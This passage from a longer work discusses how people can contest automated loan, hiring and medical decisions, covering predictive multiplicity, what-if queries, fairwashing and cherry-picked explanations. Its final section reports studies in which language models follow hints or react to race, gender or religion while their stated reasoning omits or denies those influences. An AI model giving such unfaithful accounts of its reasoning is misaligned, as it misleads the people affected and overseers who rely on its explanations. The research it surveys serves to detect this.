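Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can reach the top two levels. The simplest is proof that the bank used wrong feature values. If the model decides correctly when the file is correct, and the applicant's true values would have led to a different decision, the original decision was wrong. In the running example, the corrected file scores 0.82, which is above the threshold. The argument assumes that the model is reliable, which a bank can hardly dispute while using the model to refuse people.

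The applicant has to prove the error as well as its effect on the score, because someone who really missed a payment can also ask what the score would be without it. Applicants have good reason to report only the mistakes that hurt them. If the file also overstated the applicant's income, correcting both errors might leave the score below 0.80. The bank is therefore entitled to check the rest of the file before it reverses the decision.

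### Equally good models that disagree

An applicant whose file is correct may be able to rely on predictive multiplicity instead. If the bank repeated its training procedure on the same data, arbitrary choices such as the random seed that starts the process would produce a somewhat different model each time. Suppose the bank draws 20 such models at random, and 8 approve this applicant while 12 refuse.

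Given the bank's threshold, one of the two decisions is correct for this file, although nobody knows which. If approval is correct, the 12 models that refuse are wrong, which is 60% of them. If refusal is correct, the 8 that approve are wrong, which is 40%. Either way, at least 40% of the models get this applicant wrong. More generally,

P(a randomly drawn model is wrong about this person) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

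so the estimated lower bound here is 0.40.

The 40% is the chance that a randomly drawn model would approve the applicant, before anyone knows which model the bank will end up with. It is not the chance that the bank's refusal was wrong. The bank's model turned out to be one of the 60% that refuse, and if refusal was the correct decision, there is nothing to reverse. To work out the chance that this refusal was wrong, someone would also need to know how likely it was that approval was correct, and the count of models does not provide that.

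The bound assumes that the applicant's data is accurate and that the bank's model comes from the same random process as the other 20. The argument therefore weakens if the bank has good reason to think its model is better than the rest. The bank must also draw the set fairly, because it could hide the disagreement by choosing 20 near-copies. Freiesleben and colleagues would have the bank draw the models at random and without regard to the applicant's features. One set can then serve every applicant, which saves work.

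Twenty models give only a rough estimate. Eight approvals out of 20 are compatible with a true approval share from about 19% to 64%. The estimated share of models in the minority also tends to be too low in small samples. If the models were really split evenly, sets of 20 would give a minority share of about 41% on average, instead of 50%. If all 20 agreed, the estimate would be zero, but they could still share a mistake from their common training data.

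Freiesleben and colleagues include multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. A split of 8 to 12 seems too weak for that. Some people got their loans by an equally narrow margin and will never complain. Reversing only the refusals that people contest would in effect set a lower threshold for those who complain. The split is better used as a reason to review the case, and the spread of scores can help the bank decide what to look for. If all 20 scores lie between 0.78 and 0.82, the applicant is a borderline case and one more relevant fact might decide it. If they range from 0.55 to 0.95, the bank knows very little about people like this applicant and ought to find out more.

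### Evidence the model never had

The third kind of evidence consists of facts that the model does not use. A professor who suspects a student of cheating can look at earlier drafts and change their mind, but a model cannot use the drafts if its fixed list of features omits them. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence if taking them into account would change the decision.

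In a medical example from Huang and Grote, a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that in their example leaves patients with too much iron. Even if the model is right about 95% of people, Yaojun has a specific reason to think he is among the other 5%.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that decision makers should use all the available evidence. They support this with a theorem that, if the models are as good as possible, using more evidence does not increase the average number of people misjudged. The proof works for a threshold of 0.5 but not for the bank's 0.80. Suppose 100 applicants each have a repayment probability of 0.85. The bank approves them all and misjudges the 15 who default. Extra evidence then splits them into 50 people at 0.95 and 50 at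 0.75. The bank now refuses the second group, most of whom would have repaid, and misjudges about 40 people in total.

The extra evidence is still worth considering because it reduces the cost of the bank's mistakes, not because it reduces their number. A threshold of 0.80 implies that the bank considers a default four times as bad as turning away a good customer. With mistakes weighted that way, the bank's losses fall from 60 units to 47.5.

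In practice, the bank has no model that can score every kind of evidence an applicant might bring. The applicant has to persuade a reviewer that, say, ten years of prompt rent payments should raise a score of 0.73 above 0.80. The outcome of this negotiation will depend on how free the reviewer is to depart from the score.

### How a what-if query works

A what-if query is the most direct way to find out whether a mistake affected the outcome. In the loan example, it would go as follows:

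1. The applicant obtains the file and finds the missed payment.
2. The bank reruns the version of the model that made the decision on the original file, to check that it still gives 0.73.
3. The bank removes the missed payment, updates any features calculated from it, such as the number of late payments, and changes nothing else.
4. The model gives 0.82, which the bank compares with the threshold of 0.80.
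5. The applicant proves that the payment belongs to someone else.

Huang and Grote want people to choose a limited number of queries themselves, because a deployer that picks the counterfactuals can leave out any that would embarrass it. Behm, for instance, could ask about the personality test instead of being told only that a PhD would have helped.

Stewart's more detailed version of such a scheme would give anyone who receives an adverse decision 30 days to request access to a test version of the system. They could then submit up to 50 altered inputs, and the system would return a score, a confidence interval and a percentile rank for each. They would have grounds to appeal to an independent adjudicator if an alteration changed the result enough, for example by flipping the decision or moving them more than 15 percentile points. If the deployer had not kept the version that made the decision,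 the adjudicator would presume in the person's favour.

Stewart imagines Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whose application scores 0.42 against a threshold of 0.60. Changing the graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, and replacing "Maria Gonzalez" with "Michael Gordon" raises it to 0.58. Replacing two older technologies on the CV with newer ones gives 0.69.

These results are less conclusive than the loan applicant's because Maria replaces true entries with false ones instead of correcting an error. Her queries show what the system reacts to, but not that she deserved an interview. If the employer may not take age into account, the reaction to the graduation year could be enough for a complaint. The new name changes both apparent sex and apparent ethnicity, so Maria would need further queries to separate their effects. The technologies may reflect a real difference in skills.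 Stewart accepts that people will dispute which changes should make no difference, and leaves that to the adjudicator. The 15-point limit is provisional because it relies partly on informal tests of how much scores vary by chance.

### Gaming, copying, privacy and effort

Deployers may worry that applicants will use queries to learn how to cheat. Stewart replies that 50 queries cover less than 1% of the possible inputs to a typical system, but an applicant can cheat without knowing how the whole system behaves. If the decision changes above a certain income, ten queries are enough to locate that threshold to within about a thousandth of the income range. Checking what applicants claim, as lenders can with income, is better protection. Stewart also points out that campaigners have tested landlords for discrimination with matched applications since 1968, and that the widespread gaming people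 predicted never happened. For fraud detection, where people have strong reasons to evade the system, Stewart would allow only licensed representatives to run the tests.

Copying the model is a more serious risk, at least for simple models. If a lender uses logistic regression with 20 numerical features, 21 well-chosen queries that return exact scores are enough to calculate every weight. Copying a complex model takes far more queries, but applicants can pool theirs, and 1,000 people with 50 each would have 50,000. Stewart proposes monthly limits and software that looks for coordinated patterns. A deployer could also return only the decision, which reveals much less than a score and would still have been enough for the loan applicant. Rudin, who wants lenders to use models that people can read, would presumably see little harm in copies of the simple ones.

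Huang and Grote add that queries may leak sensitive information. Methods that protect privacy work only if the number of queries is limited, but each additional query improves the person's chances of finding the error. They suggest setting the limit according to what is at stake, which seems right but doesn't settle how many queries to allow.

The burden on the person is probably the hardest problem. Huang and Grote compare it to visiting a doctor with an unexplained headache. Patients know more about their own lives than the doctor does, but they don't know which facts matter. Behm might never have thought to ask about the personality test. Huang and Grote therefore propose providing case workers who know the law and the system. Stewart would have the deployer run a standard set of 10 to 15 tests for anyone who asks and report the results in plain language.

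Both remedies cost money. Stewart expects few people to use the right, noting that US consumers file about 8 million credit-report disputes a year, while 200 million people have active credit. The analogy is imperfect because an automatic test would be easier to request than a dispute is to file. Deployers could cheat by making the test version behave better than the live one, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced audits to catch such cheating.

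### Which evidence exposes which error

| Type of error | Example | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The file includes a stranger's missed payment | The file, proof of the true facts, and one what-if query |
| Model | One late payment outweighs ten years of prompt ones | What-if queries or a readable scoring rule to show the weight, and repayment data on similar people to show that it is wrong |
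| Threshold | The software uses 0.80 although the bank's policy is 0.70 | The written policy and the decision log |
| Unlawful criterion | Changing only the applicant's race changes the decision | What-if queries on that feature, and statistics comparing groups |
| Missing circumstances | The file leaves out ten years of rent payments | New evidence from the applicant, and a reviewer free to consider it |

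An applicant may instead object that 0.80 is too strict. No record can prove this, because it concerns how much risk the bank ought to accept. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such disputes aside.

Unlawful criteria are harder to find than the table suggests. Huang and Grote point out that a system might reject a non-white woman whom it would have accepted as a white man, but not if only her race or only her sex had been different. Testing each feature separately would miss this, and testing every combination of changes to six yes-or-no features would take 63 queries, more than Stewart's 50. A system can also discriminate through a stand-in such as a postcode. Walmsley notes that bias is easier to detect across a group, where it shows up in statistics, than in a single decision, for which a deployer can usually find a plausible excuse.

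Mistakes in the model itself are the hardest for one person to prove. A what-if query can show that a late payment lowers the score by 9 points out of 100, but not whether that deduction is justified. Checking this would require comparing the model's estimates with whether similar people repaid, but the bank observes repayment only for the people it approved. Interpreting the network would not solve this problem, because even a complete account of how the model calculates the deduction would not show how many refused applicants would have repaid.

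## Experiments on explanation tools: disagreement, instability and manipulation

A bank that has to explain a refusal can run LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual generator on its model and send the applicant the result. Researchers have tested these tools, mostly on public datasets about loans and crime, and found three problems. Different methods explain the same decision differently, a single method can change its explanation when someone reruns it or alters a setting, and a deployer can select or engineer the explanation it wants. Each problem needs its own remedy. For example, more computing time can make an unstable method more consistent, but it can't stop a bank from manipulating its explanations.

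### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described two explanations of the same loan refusal. A past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, and instead looked at the top features, their order and their signs.

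Krishna and colleagues based measures on these habits. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also have the same rank in both. If one method lists income, debt and age and another lists debt, income and age, feature agreement is 1 but rank agreement is only 1/3.

They then applied six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, so features that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. Disagreement was generally worse on the German credit data, which has 20 features instead of seven. It was worst on news articles, where every word is a feature and most pairs of methods matched on fewer than 10% of the top 11 positions.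 On images, LIME and SHAP shared 95% of their top features when both divided the picture into regions, but Integrated Gradients and another gradient method, compared pixel by pixel, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Random noise probably doesn't account for much of this disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues ran the sampling methods until more samples made little difference, or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. A more likely cause is that the methods measure different things. For the applicant in the earlier two-feature model, a method that varies one feature at a time gives income a value of zero, while SHAP gives it 0.125. Both numbers are correct, but an applicant who receives only one cannot tell what it measures.

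The specialists also lacked a good way to settle such conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to about two dozen researchers and practitioners. In 86% of responses, participants either applied an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods agree more, which lets developers control how much the methods disagree. This could be convenient for developers who use explanations as one check among several. It seems less helpful when an applicant disputes a bank's decision, because two methods can agree while both leaving out what the applicant needs, and by reducing the disagreement the bank would have removed a warning sign.

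### One method, several answers

SHAP software often uses a random sample as its baseline, also called the background. In the two-feature model, the attribution for income is half the share of people in the sample who have a clean record but a low income. If that share is a quarter in the population, the correct attribution is 0.125. With a sample of ten people, the attribution would be 0 about 6% of the time and at least 0.25, twice the correct value, about 8% of the time. With 100 people, the typical error falls to about 0.02.

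Real models have more features, which adds a second source of error. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) uses 100 background people and at most 1,024 combinations of features. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so this limit covers about one in a thousand. The paper separates instability in the explanation from instability in the model by changing the explainer's random seed while keeping the model fixed, then changing the model while keeping the seed fixed. A bank can reduce instability in the explanation by using more background people or more combinations. Instability in the model is a form of predictive multiplicity, and more computation on the explanation will not remove it.

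Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, give examples of how much explanations depend on the choice of model. They trained a linear regression and a random forest on a diabetes dataset. The two agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP explained the same prediction differently for each model. On the German credit data, they generated counterfactuals for a typical person under one model and tried them on another that had made the same decision, and fewer than half changed the second model's decision.

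The problem is worse for outsiders, who may have to explain an imitation of the system. The Markup, a news organisation, could not query Amazon's product rankings, so it trained a random forest to imitate them and applied SHAP to the imitation. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the audit with five imitations, all between 69% and 72% accurate. Whether Amazon owned the brand was the most important feature in all five, but its share of total importance ranged from 26% to 100%. In one imitation, a random forest with default settings, a column of random noise accounted for 23% of the importance. Amazon could reasonably have dismissed most findings beyond the brand effect as accidents of the imitation.

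### Models built to look fair

Fairwashing means making a biased model look fair through its explanations. The best-known demonstration is by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They relied on the fact that both methods probe a model with artificial records, many of which look nothing like a real person. A deployer can therefore train a detector to tell real records from artificial ones and build a model e that switches between two rules:

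e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the biased rule that decides real cases, and ψ is a harmless rule that only the explanation method sees.

Slack and colleagues made f as biased as possible. On COMPAS records of 6,172 defendants, it labelled every African-American defendant, and nobody else, high risk. On data about 1,994 US communities, it predicted violent crime from racial composition alone, and on the German credit data it used only gender. The harmless rule used one or two decoy features, such as a made-up column unrelated to race.

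LIME failed almost completely. With one decoy, it ranked the decoy first for every test case in the COMPAS and crime data and for 91% of those in the credit data. For one defendant, the weight on race went from −0.42 to 0 and the decoy received 0.42. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. One decoy pushed race or gender out of first place in 84% of the COMPAS cases, 85% of the credit cases and all the crime cases, but with two decoys the COMPAS and crime figures fell to 67% and 71%. Fooling SHAP also had a drawback for the attacker, because the models built to do it made the same decision as the biased rule in only 75% to 91% of real cases, whereas those built to fool LIME matched it every time.

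Changing the settings of LIME or SHAP did not defeat the attack. Running both methods may help, since the models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, although some built to fool SHAP also partly fooled LIME.

These models are deliberately exaggerated, and the experiments are not evidence that any lender has built one. They do show that a model can discriminate even when its explanation gives no sign of it. They also suggest that counting decisions by race is a better test, because a disguised model still discriminates against real people. Such a count would have exposed the COMPAS model at once.

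Such a count can miss subtler bias. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) describe a model that approves two groups equally but penalises debt more heavily in one of them. They regard fairwashing as a risk inherent in all post-hoc explanations and conclude that such methods can never certify that a model reasons fairly. One reason is that an auditor cannot determine from observed data what caused an output without adding assumptions about cause and effect.

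### When the two sides want different things

A bank can get a convenient explanation without disguising its model. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the same thing from an explanation, from adversarial ones, such as a dispute between a bank and an applicant it refused. Because the applicant may use the explanation against the bank, the bank has a reason to prefer one that is hard to contest.

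The bank also has a wide range of defensible choices for the explanation method, its settings, the model and often the comparison population. Bordt and colleagues ran four methods on one person's result from a single model and got visibly different charts, with the first feature prominent in one and the ninth in another. For each individual in the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals. In a toy example, they moved nearly all the attribution from one feature to another by changing the comparison population from the person's own group to everyone.

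Bordt and colleagues then consider an outside examiner who wants to check the bank's explanations. The examiner must be able to query the model even to confirm that an explanation is related to it. But an examiner who can do that can test the model directly for discrimination, and should ignore the bank's explanations. With source code and training data, the examiner could rule out crude tampering, but would still have no correct explanation to compare the bank's with. They admit that nobody yet knows how far such tests can establish what matters legally.

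The argument is convincing for a trained examiner with time to run thousands of tests, but less so for an applicant, who may not know what to test. If an attribution list put a recent missed payment at the top, the applicant in the running example, who has never missed one, would immediately know what to dispute. Even an explanation that is poor evidence can give an applicant a useful lead, unless the bank has chosen one that leaves it out.

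Bordt and colleagues also say that a complicated model has no unique "true reason" for a decision. That is right about dividing a score among 20 features, but a what-if query still has a definite answer.

### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) ask in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* whether an auditor could catch a deployer that picks explanations to suit itself. In their example, Bob's model refuses Alice a loan. Bob tells her that she would have been accepted with up to €10,000 more income and two more years of work. He does not tell her that she would also have been accepted if she were a man. Bob has said that he prefers explanations with fewer changes, and the one about gender has fewer, so he has broken his own rule.

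Their definition generalises this. A deployer's procedure consists of the models and explanation methods it considers, a utility function that scores the candidate explanations, and a way of breaking ties. Together these rank every explanation e that the procedure could produce for a person x. The deployer has cherry-picked if it reports an explanation with

rankₓ(e) > 1

Under this definition, any explanation except the top-ranked one counts as cherry-picked. The definition assumes that the deployer chose a sensible procedure before seeing the candidate explanations.

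A deployer can get round this by choosing the ranking rule afterwards. In one of their examples, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan. Two of the five candidate explanations are these:

| What would have led to approval | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Being male, with an income of €28,000 | 2 | √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044 |
| An income of €26,000, a permanent job and being 31 | 3 | √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025 |

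The distance comes from scaling income and age from 0 to 1 and counting a change of gender or job type as 1. The explanation that mentions gender ranks first among the five if the rule is to change as few features as possible, but the other explanation ranks first if the rule is to minimise distance. Both rules are standard, so a deployer that wants to hide the role of gender can look at the candidates and then announce the second rule. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance".

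Hinns and colleagues consider three levels of access for the auditor. With full procedural access, the auditor gets the models, methods, ranking rule, code and random seeds that the deployer says it used. They tested this with a random forest trained on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records, and DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals. The deployer secretly avoided any explanation that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. When it claimed to rank by distance, the auditor reran the procedure and found better explanations that the deployer had withheld. When it claimed to rank by the number of changes, many explanations tied, and the auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases but found evidence of the manipulation in eight of the first 100. At that rate, an auditor who chose cases at random would need about 36 for a 95% chance of finding one that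 revealed it.

Even with a larger sample, the auditor sees only the procedure that the deployer has declared. Rerunning that procedure can prove that it could have produced the reported explanation, but cannot rule out that the deployer first tried 50 other seeds, two other methods and another ranking rule, and then declared the combination it liked.

An auditor with only partial access, who lacks the seeds or the model itself, for example, might look for explanations of suspiciously low quality. Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE 200 times on the same 500 people and, in half of the runs, barred it from changing sensitive features. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the censored run produced explanations with fewer changes on average, so by that measure it looked better than the uncensored run. This can happen because the version of DiCE they used swaps in values from other people's records at random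 and stops at the first combination that works, so excluding some features can keep it from making pointless changes. New seeds often altered the explanations as much as the censorship did, and switching to another DiCE method altered them more than new seeds did.

At the lowest level, the auditor has only the explanations, perhaps because a group of refused applicants has pooled them. Hinns and colleagues prove that nobody can detect cherry-picking from these alone if the model and explanation method could be anything. Detection can be possible if the deployer has committed to a simple type of model. Suppose a bank claims to use a linear scorecard, but the pooled explanations imply that it approves one gender only above €50,000 and the other only below it. No linear model can do that, so the bank has misdescribed either its model or its explanations.

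Hinns and colleagues conclude that regulators should rely less on catching cherry-picking and more on removing the opportunity for it. They want deployers to disclose the complete procedure, including every seed and the amount of computing, measured in model evaluations rather than minutes. Where randomness is unavoidable, they want deployers to declare a set of seeds in advance or combine results from several seeds. In fields such as banking, they recommend shared standards for the models, methods and ranking rules.

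Fixing the procedure in advance seems right, but it matters who fixes it, because a bank that writes its own can privately test a dozen versions before declaring one. Even an openly declared standard for recourse explanations might sensibly exclude gender, and a bank that followed it would not be cherry-picking under the definition. Alice would still have to ask for a what-if query on gender to learn what she needed to contest the decision.

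### Detection and resistance

Researchers have also looked for ways to detect fairwashing. In one form of it, a deployer trains a simple stand-in model to imitate the black box and tunes it to look fairer. An auditor can check whether the stand-in imitates the black box much less accurately for some groups than for others. A large gap is suspicious, but stand-ins built in good faith have gaps too, and Hinns and colleagues cite work showing that no test can rule out fairwashing in general. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack on LIME and SHAP.

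Rawal and colleagues avoid that attack by never sending the model an artificial record. Their Rule of Thumb method looks only at decisions the system has already made and learns to predict them with a sum of separate functions, one for each feature:

predicted output = F(G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ))

G is the starting guess for a person we know nothing about, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is the adjustment for learning that feature j has the value xⱼ. For yes-or-no decisions, F turns the total into a probability. During training, the method hides random sets of features, so the remaining adjustments must still give a reasonable prediction. A feature's importance is the size of its adjustment. The method needs no extra runs of the model for each explanation, while by default LIME needs 5,000 and SHAP 500.

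Rawal and colleagues rebuilt the models from Slack and colleagues' attack and recorded how often each method ranked race or gender first, which was the right answer every time:

| Data and number of decoys | LIME | Rule of Thumb on the same model | SHAP | Rule of Thumb on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| COMPAS, 1 | 0% | 100% | 1.9% | 100% |
| COMPAS, 2 | 0.3% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
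| Communities and Crime, 1 | 0% | 89.5% | 4% | 90.5% |
| Communities and Crime, 2 | 0% | 91% | 1% | 90% |

The method clearly succeeded, but the test was favourable to it. Each model used a single feature for real cases, which is about the easiest pattern to detect for a method that looks for good predictors. The method also depends on the records it is given, so a deployer could distort its results by providing a selective sample.

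The bigger limitation is that a feature can predict a decision without affecting it. Rudin made this objection to ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. Rawal and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that it can include features the model never received. This does help in investigating unequal treatment, but if race only helped to predict a refusal, telling the applicant that race was a reason for it would be misleading.

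In another experiment, Rawal and colleagues transformed a diabetes dataset to remove the information about age, then trained a model on the result. LIME and SHAP still gave age some importance, while Rule of Thumb gave it almost none. Rawal and colleagues count Rule of Thumb's result as a success, since a scientist studying diabetes would want to know that age carried no information. But LIME and SHAP reflect how the model's prediction changes when someone alters the recorded age, which would matter to a person whose file contained the wrong age.

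### Where nobody has a reason to mislead

Bordt and colleagues do not object to explanation tools in debugging, scientific research or medical software that a company develops with the doctors who will use it. A developer who gets a strange attribution can try another method, retrain the model or directly test the suspicion it raises. A wrong lead wastes some of the developer's time, but no one is refused a loan because of it. Being able to generate many different counterfactuals also helps when the aim is to find faults.

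The tools can be inaccurate even when people use them in good faith. Bordt and colleagues found that, on a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. A developer who judged the model by whether its explanations looked sensible could have approved one that had learned nothing useful from its training data.

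The tools are safer for deciding what to check next. Suppose the bank's developers noticed that missed payments dominated the explanations for applicants with very common names. That would not prove anything about the model, but it would be a good reason to check how the bank matches payment records to people. The developers might then find the stranger's missed payment before the applicant had to.

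## Experiments on language models that explain their own answers

A language model can explain its output without a separate tool such as LIME or SHAP. A bank could give it an applicant's file, ask for a decision with reasons, and copy the reply into a letter. The letter would be easier to read than a list of attributions, but the explanation in it might not be true. Researchers have tested such explanations on exam questions, job applications, loan files and medical cases.

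### Stated reasons are more output

A language model turns the words of a prompt into long lists of numbers, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls activations, and then turns these back into words. It builds its reply a piece at a time, calculating each piece from all the text so far. The model produces its explanation for a refusal by the same process as the refusal, and nothing forces the explanation to match the calculation behind the decision.

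Reasons written after a decision cannot have influenced it. Many models now write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model then calculates its answer partly from those steps, so they can affect it. But the activations can also carry influences that never appear in the text. In the running example, the stranger's missed payment might push the model towards refusal from the start, and the model might then write three sensible sentences that mention only a short credit history.

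Researchers cannot read the model's calculation directly, so they test an explanation's faithfulness by changing one factor. They see whether the answer changes and check whether the explanation cites that factor. If the bank's model refuses the applicant with the missed payment but approves the same file without it, an explanation that mentions only credit history has left out the factor that changed the decision. The test can only catch the omission of factors that researchers think to change.

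### Hints that change the answer

The best-known early test is in Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they added suggestive features to prompts, such as an answer credited to an expert. The models' answers moved towards the suggestion, but their reasoning did not mention it.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so detail is not a sign that an explanation is honest. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a model's answer followed a hint but its text denied that the question contained one.

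Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that option, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. A hint counted as influential if the answer changed to the option it suggested, which happened 10,276 times. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not clearly acknowledge hints more often.

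These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's main measure used a language model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second measure, which began by searching for keywords, gave 82.6% overall. For the professor hint, the main measure gave 53.9% and the second gave 97.3%. Reasoning can easily mention that a professor favours an option without giving this as a reason to choose it. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1, 74.8%, is also almost twice Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. A model's "faithfulness rate" therefore means little without the details of the test.

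The most important finding for a refusal letter is that the models acknowledged the hint far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. These models produce a long reasoning text and then a short final answer. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the final answer about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but a short answer naturally leaves things out. Either way, a bank that kept only the final answer would lose most of the evidence about what influenced that answer.

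*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning is not always unfaithful when it leaves out a hint. The hint might lead the model to a sound argument that it would otherwise have missed, and the text might report that argument accurately. This objection is fair for exam questions, but it is weaker when the unmentioned factor is an applicant's religion. The applicant needs to know that religion affected the decision, even if the argument it led to was about debt.

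### Hiring, lending and university admissions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés and changed only the signs of a candidate's race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With simple prompts, interview rates were nearly equal. When the prompt also included a description of a real company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

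Where the gaps were statistically significant, Karvonen and Marks searched the models' stated reasons for keywords and had another model review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They also found none in the reasons given for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision had flipped with the candidate's apparent race or gender. Removing names would not solve the problem, because models also reacted to membership of a historically Black college's alumni network. The pattern is not limited to American résumés. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women on Japanese résumés, even when instructed to disregard name and gender.

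Somebody had to suspect race and gender in order to run these tests. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for suspects. One language model reads a few sample files and proposes factors that might matter. Software then writes two versions of each file, one with the factor and one without, and the model under test decides both. The method flags a factor if it shifts decisions significantly and the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the cases that flipped. They tested seven models, mostly from 2025, with these results:

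| Decision | What the file suggested | Rise in acceptance rate (percentage points) | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | A woman rather than a man | 2.8 to 5.1 | 5 |
| Job interview | A Black rather than a White candidate | 2.7 to 5.1 | 5 |
| Loan | A woman rather than a man | 1.5 to 2.8 | 5 |
| Loan | Good English | 2.1 to 4.8 | 3 |
| Loan | A formal writing style | 3.3 to 4.4 | 2 |
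| Loan | An ethnic minority applicant | 2.0 to 6.0 | 2 |
| University place | A woman rather than a man | 2.6 to 6.0 | 3 |
| University place | An ethnic minority applicant | 2.6 to 5.8 | 4 |

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan file and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. When it rejected the loan, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem. When it approved the loan, it said that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A letter based on either reply would have looked reasonable, and only someone who saw both replies could tell that the ratio did not explain the different decisions.

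Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, so some of these factors might be legitimate. The altered files may also differ in more than the intended factor, although a quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors for this reason. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants, the method detected 34 of the 40 instructions.

Under their definition, a factor counts as cited even when the reasoning dismisses it. In loan cases, Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to the decision. If the background shifted the decision anyway, the explanation would be false and the method would not flag it, a gap that matters for contesting decisions.

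### Separating influence from chance

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so a single changed answer proves little. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an experiment in which six models used as clinical agents changed their action in 2.5% to 23.7% of pairs of runs with identical prompts.

Chance flips go both ways, so they tend to cancel out in averages over thousands of files but can still account for many individual cases. In the religion result, an effect of 3.7 points over 2,500 loan files means about 93 more approvals with a minority religion than with a majority one. The reported p-value implies that roughly 220 decisions flipped in that direction and 130 in the other. The surplus is strong evidence that religion mattered. But if the 130 flips were chance, a similar number in the other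 direction probably were too, and religion would have caused only about a quarter of all the flips. The reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped cases, which seems very low but would be less damning if religion had made no difference in most of them.

Medical studies give mixed evidence on whether a patient's identity changes a model's decision, and most did not check the model's stated reasons. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a study by Omar and colleagues, who tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each and found differences by race, housing and income that had no medical justification. Young and Matthews cite their own earlier audit of emergency triage, in which changing the patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model, though some of those changes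 were presumably due to chance.

Their study of pain treatment measured how much the models' answers varied by chance and found no bias. They gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, cases that were identical except for the patient's race and sex. None of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. Ratings of pain severity were equivalent to within one point out of ten. The evidence on opioids was weaker, and the first of their two studies could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. They also cite a preregistered study of names in hiring, lending and triage, which found no significant effect in any of 36 planned comparisons. A deployer therefore cannot assume that its model is biased, or in which direction, without testing it.

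The choice of model made a far larger difference. The reference patient, a White man, got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. This resembles predictive multiplicity, though these models were not known to be equally accurate. A patient would not learn from a single model's explanation that most other models would have decided differently.

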